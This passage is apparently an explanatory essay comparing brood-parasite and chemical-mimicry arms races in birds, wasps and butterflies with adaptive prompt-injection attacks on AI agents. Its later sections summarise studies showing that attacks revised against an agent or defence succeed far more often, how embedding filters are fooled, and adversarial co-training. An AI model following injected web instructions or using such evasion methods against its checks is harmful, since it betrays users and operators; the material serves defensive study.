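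Testing whether hosts evolve away from their mimics requires measurements of both species over many generations. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) measured 414 tawny-flanked prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid in Zambia between 1970 and 2020. They combined six features, including the number of markings and how much these varied in size and position, into a single complexity score. Prinias lay the more complex eggs, and they are more likely to reject an egg whose complexity differs from that of their own. Selection should therefore favour more complex eggs in both species, because added complexity makes cuckoo finch eggs a closer match for prinia eggs and makes prinia eggs easier to tell from cuckoo finch eggs.

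The researchers estimated that complexity rose by 16% between the older eggs, mostly from the 1980s, and those laid from 2012 onwards, but the mimicry did not detectably improve. The complexity of a host egg and a parasite egg typically differed by a factor of about 1.58 in the older sample and 1.52 in the recent one. A classifier using complexity alone identified the species correctly for 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones. The cuckoo finches had evolved quickly, but the host eggs they mimicked had also changed.

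The older sample contained only 34 cuckoo finch eggs, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in the mimicry. Their estimates showed a faster rise in the parasites, but the difference was not significant. The study is also correlational, so something else might have made both species' eggs more complex. Dixit and colleagues consider the most likely alternative explanations weak. The main nest predators are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and heat, and a warming climate should favour fewer dark markings rather than more.

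### Hosts that can change their scent and hosts that can't

A host may be unable to change a trait that a mimic copies if it needs that trait for something else. Castillo, Wurdack and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for a chemical arms race*, compared five species of cuckoo wasp with seven species of solitary wasp whose nests they parasitise. Four of the hosts hunt bees and other wasps, and coat this prey in hydrocarbons that keep mould off. The coating closely matches the scent on their own bodies, so a female that changed her scent might lose her stored food to mould. The other three hosts hunt beetles, which are less prone to mould, and do not coat them.

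The beetle hunters' scents had moved further from those of their parasites. On a scale where 1 means that two groups' scents do not overlap, the beetle hunters scored above 0.99 against their parasites in every comparison, while the hosts that preserve their prey scored between 0.66 and 0.93. Among the beetle hunters, females' scents also differed more between species than males' did. This fits the arms-race explanation, because the parasites enter females' nests and mimic females.

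The two groups barely differed on a second measure, the average chemical distance between female hosts and female parasites, which was 0.58 for beetle hunters and 0.57 for the others. The overlap score depends partly on how much individuals of one species vary, which may explain why the two measures disagree. The parasites within each host group are also one another's closest relatives, so the study offers fewer independent comparisons than one would expect from 12 species.

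Mating patterns can also limit how a host evolves defences. In Denmark, caterpillars of the Alcon blue butterfly, *Maculinea alcon*, live in the nests of two ant species, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*. *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* (Nash, Als and colleagues, 2008) reports geographic patterns in surface chemistry that suggest an arms race with *M. rubra* but not with *M. ruginodis*.

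In the European Commission's *Study observes co-evolutionary arms race between caterpillar and ant* (CORDIS), David Nash attributes the difference to how the ants breed. *M. rubra* colonies tend to multiply by splitting, so neighbouring colonies are close relatives and can adapt to local parasites together. *M. ruginodis* mates over longer distances. Genes from places without the butterfly therefore dilute any resistance that evolves where the butterfly lives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Smell-wars between butterflies and ants* (2008).

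Close local matching does not by itself prove that a host has evolved in response to a parasite. The *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars described earlier match different host ants in Spain and Poland. Thomas and colleagues found that 28% of the Polish caterpillars entered nests of *Myrmica schencki*, the Spanish host, but none of these emerged as adults. Survival followed a similar pattern in laboratory colonies of ants from a part of France without the butterfly. Those ants had presumably not adapted to either form of the caterpillar, so the experiment shows that the caterpillars had specialised, but not that the ants had changed in response.

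### How an arms race can end

Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways an evolutionary arms race could turn out. One side may drive the other extinct, one or both may reach a state they cannot improve on, or the two may cycle indefinitely. Prinias and cuckoo finches still seem to be evolving in response to each other.

A host may sometimes change enough to escape its parasite. Nash found at least one site where *M. rubra* smelled very different but had no contact with the butterfly. National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* reports that he thinks these ants once had the parasite and changed so much that it abandoned them. This is hard to confirm, because an ant population that had never met the butterfly could also smell different.

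Other hosts put up with an obvious parasite. The Jacobin cuckoo lays a white egg, twice the size of a bulbul's speckled ones, in about one bulbul nest in five. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes how the bulbuls leave the egg alone and feed the chick. Accepting the egg may harm them less than trying to remove something so large or starting another nest.

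A parasite can also switch hosts. Nash suspects that the Alcon blue falls back on *M. ruginodis* when *M. rubra* becomes too resistant or too scarce. *Patterns of host use by brood parasitic Maculinea butterflies across Europe*, a review with new records from more than 100 sites, found that switching and sharing hosts were both fairly common. Switching may then lead to new specialists. At one site in California, Torres and colleagues found that kidnapper ants using three *Formica* hosts had begun to diverge in genes and scent.

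The contest may also move to another stage of the parasite's life. Levaillant's cuckoo already lays eggs that look like those of its babbler hosts, and the young cuckoos spend several weeks with the babblers after leaving the nest. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Host-Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*, found that fledglings raised by the main host in West Africa closely matched its calls between feeds. Those raised by a less common host showed little or no match, although the recordings came from few birds.

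### Attacks that adapt to a defence

Attackers of AI agents can adapt many times in an afternoon. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used 1,024 tasks to test seven agents against malicious instructions in web content. The original instructions succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. The study then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text in response to what the agent did, and success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

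Defences added to an agent can fail when attackers adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested pop-ups on web pages against two types of agent. One defence, SnapGuard, seemed fairly effective until the researchers adapted the attack to it.

An exception comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model's stream of text. The table compares success rates before and after adaptation. The tests define success differently, so the rates can be compared within a row but not between rows.

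| Test | Agent or defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* | SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* | ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* | DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% |
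| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

A test with fixed attacks can rank agents in the wrong order. Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 against fixed attacks, but much better than both against adapted ones. The two-type model suggests this can happen because a new defence resembles a rare host type whose mimics have not yet spread. Its early success may reflect the lack of tailored attacks more than its strength.

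*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) examined filters for groups of agents and provides the closest parallel to mimicry. These filters turn each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and remove messages or agents that look unusual. If the hostile messages used in training are very different from the harmless ones, the filter can learn to accept far too wide a range, which lets through hostile messages written to resemble ordinary ones. Similarly, a host that had met only crude forgeries might be fooled by a better one. Filtering became harder as agents repeated the hostile content over several rounds, because genuine members' messages began to look like the attacker's.

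Progent held up, but it was tested against only one hand-written adaptive attack, so a better one might have beaten it. *RAISED* (2026) had a similar problem when it used an automated tool to adapt attacks to its own defence, as most runs never found a partial success to build on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the search itself had failed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for defences outside the model. Its automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That software had an easier task than most hosts do, because its developers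 knew which secrets to look for, whereas a false report from a teammate contains no known text to search for.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers can run an arms race between an attacker and a defender before outsiders attack. *MAGIC* (2026) trains two language models against each other, one writing harmful requests and the other learning to refuse them. As the defender improved, the attacker had to find new approaches, and it combined strategies in ways that went beyond human-written templates. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the method to agents that use tools over many turns. Its attacker creates whole tasks, including the tools and data that the defender will encounter. *CoER* (2026) applies coevolution to indirect prompt injection by adaptive attackers.

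*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains groups of agents in which some try to get the system to do something unsafe, while the others have to resist and still finish their work. Each agent learns by comparing its result with its own side's average. The aim is a stable balance between attackers and defenders, which corresponds to the ending Dawkins and Krebs describe in which neither side can improve further.

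The two-type model shows how this training could go wrong. If the defender learns only from the latest attacks, it may forget how to resist older ones, which the attacker can then reuse. The two sides would keep changing without the defender getting any safer. Unlike a bird population, developers can keep every past attack and include it in later training. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, is designed to limit such forgetting. It updates its attack detectors quickly but its baseline for normal behaviour slowly, which should also make that baseline harder for an attacker to shift.

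Training of this kind prepares a defender only for attacks that its training partner can find, and some attackers find more than others. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own broke 6 with at most 25 queries each.

### Failed attempts, foresight and shared fixes

An attacker can retry more easily than a cuckoo finch, because a refused message wastes only a few seconds of computing time, while a rejected egg is lost. In the same agent-swarm tests, persistence alone raised the success rate of attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, from 13% with 150 queries to 34% with the attacker's full budget.

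Defenders can make failure more expensive. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and that each failed attempt gets the attacker blocked with probability *d*. The attacker's overall chance of success is

*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failures have no consequences for the attacker, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. If one failure in ten leads to a block, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. But this assumes that a blocked attacker cannot return under another name or practise in private. Anyone can download an open model and attack a copy of it without the operator noticing.

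The life-dinner principle should favour defenders, because they may lose money or data while the attacker loses almost nothing. But the rare-enemy principle works against them, because an operator that has never noticed an attack has little reason to pay for a defence, even if attacks are common elsewhere.

Attackers also have foresight, which evolution lacks. Over a full cycle of the two-type model, the average parasite matches half of the hosts it meets, however fast either side evolves. An attacker who can see which type is more common can always imitate it and match at least half. If 90% of agents rely on the same defence, the attacker can prepare for that one and ignore the rest. Defenders can plan too, by looking for weaknesses before they release a system, whereas a prinia population can respond only to cuckoo finches that already exist.

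Sharing defences may help agent operators more than it helps host ants. In *M. ruginodis*, interbreeding with distant populations dilutes resistance, whereas software developers can copy a fix to every agent without weakening it, including agents that nobody has attacked. Operators who do not install the fix may then serve as a refuge for the attack, much as *M. ruginodis* does for the butterfly. Attackers can also share, and the agent-swarm study tested attackers with a common database of strategies. There seems to be no comparable measurement of how quickly fixes spread among agent operators.

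Using several models protects a group from shared weaknesses less than one might hope. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents in 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 27.7%. If the agents' weaknesses had been unrelated, the attack success rates for each agent would imply a figure of at most about 13%. Attacks on Sonnet 5, the strongest agent, succeeded in about 314 tasks, and in roughly 90% of those, attacks on every other agent succeeded too. *BrowseSafe++* adapted the attacks to each agent separately, so this does not mean that one text fooled all seven, but it suggests that an attacker who can defeat the strongest model can usually defeat the others.

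### Changing keys and mixing defences

Agents can regularly replace the secret keys they use to sign messages, a practice known as *key rotation*. This is the digital version of a host changing its scent so that a mimic no longer matches it, but it works better. A new scent usually resembles the old one, so a parasite's existing copy may still be partly right, whereas a stolen key is useless once every partner has stopped accepting it. The supply of new keys is also practically unlimited, so an agent never has to reuse one that an attacker has seen.

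Rotating keys can cut off genuine partners. Suppose an agent works with 100 others, and each has a 1% chance of missing a key change. On average, every change breaks one connection, or 12 a year with monthly rotation and 365 with daily rotation. Accepting the old key for a few days after each change would prevent most of these breaks, but it would also let a thief keep using a stolen key for those days.

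Rotating a handful of filters or models is much less effective. In the two-type model, an old host type becomes safe again because its mimics die out while it is rare. But attackers can store a successful attack indefinitely, so once they have beaten each of four filters, they can attack whichever one is in use. A mix of four equally common filters still helps against an attacker who has to guess, because a prepared attack matches the filter it faces only a quarter of the time. That advantage disappears if the attacker can find out which filter a group uses.

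Groups could also vary the format of their messages, but this would make it harder for them to work together. Ten private formats would need 45 two-way translators for every group to talk to every other. A single common format avoids this, but attackers then need to learn only one format. Developers cannot change the format of an agent's card much to escape imitators, because strangers must be able to read it. The scent of wasps that preserve their prey has the same limitation.
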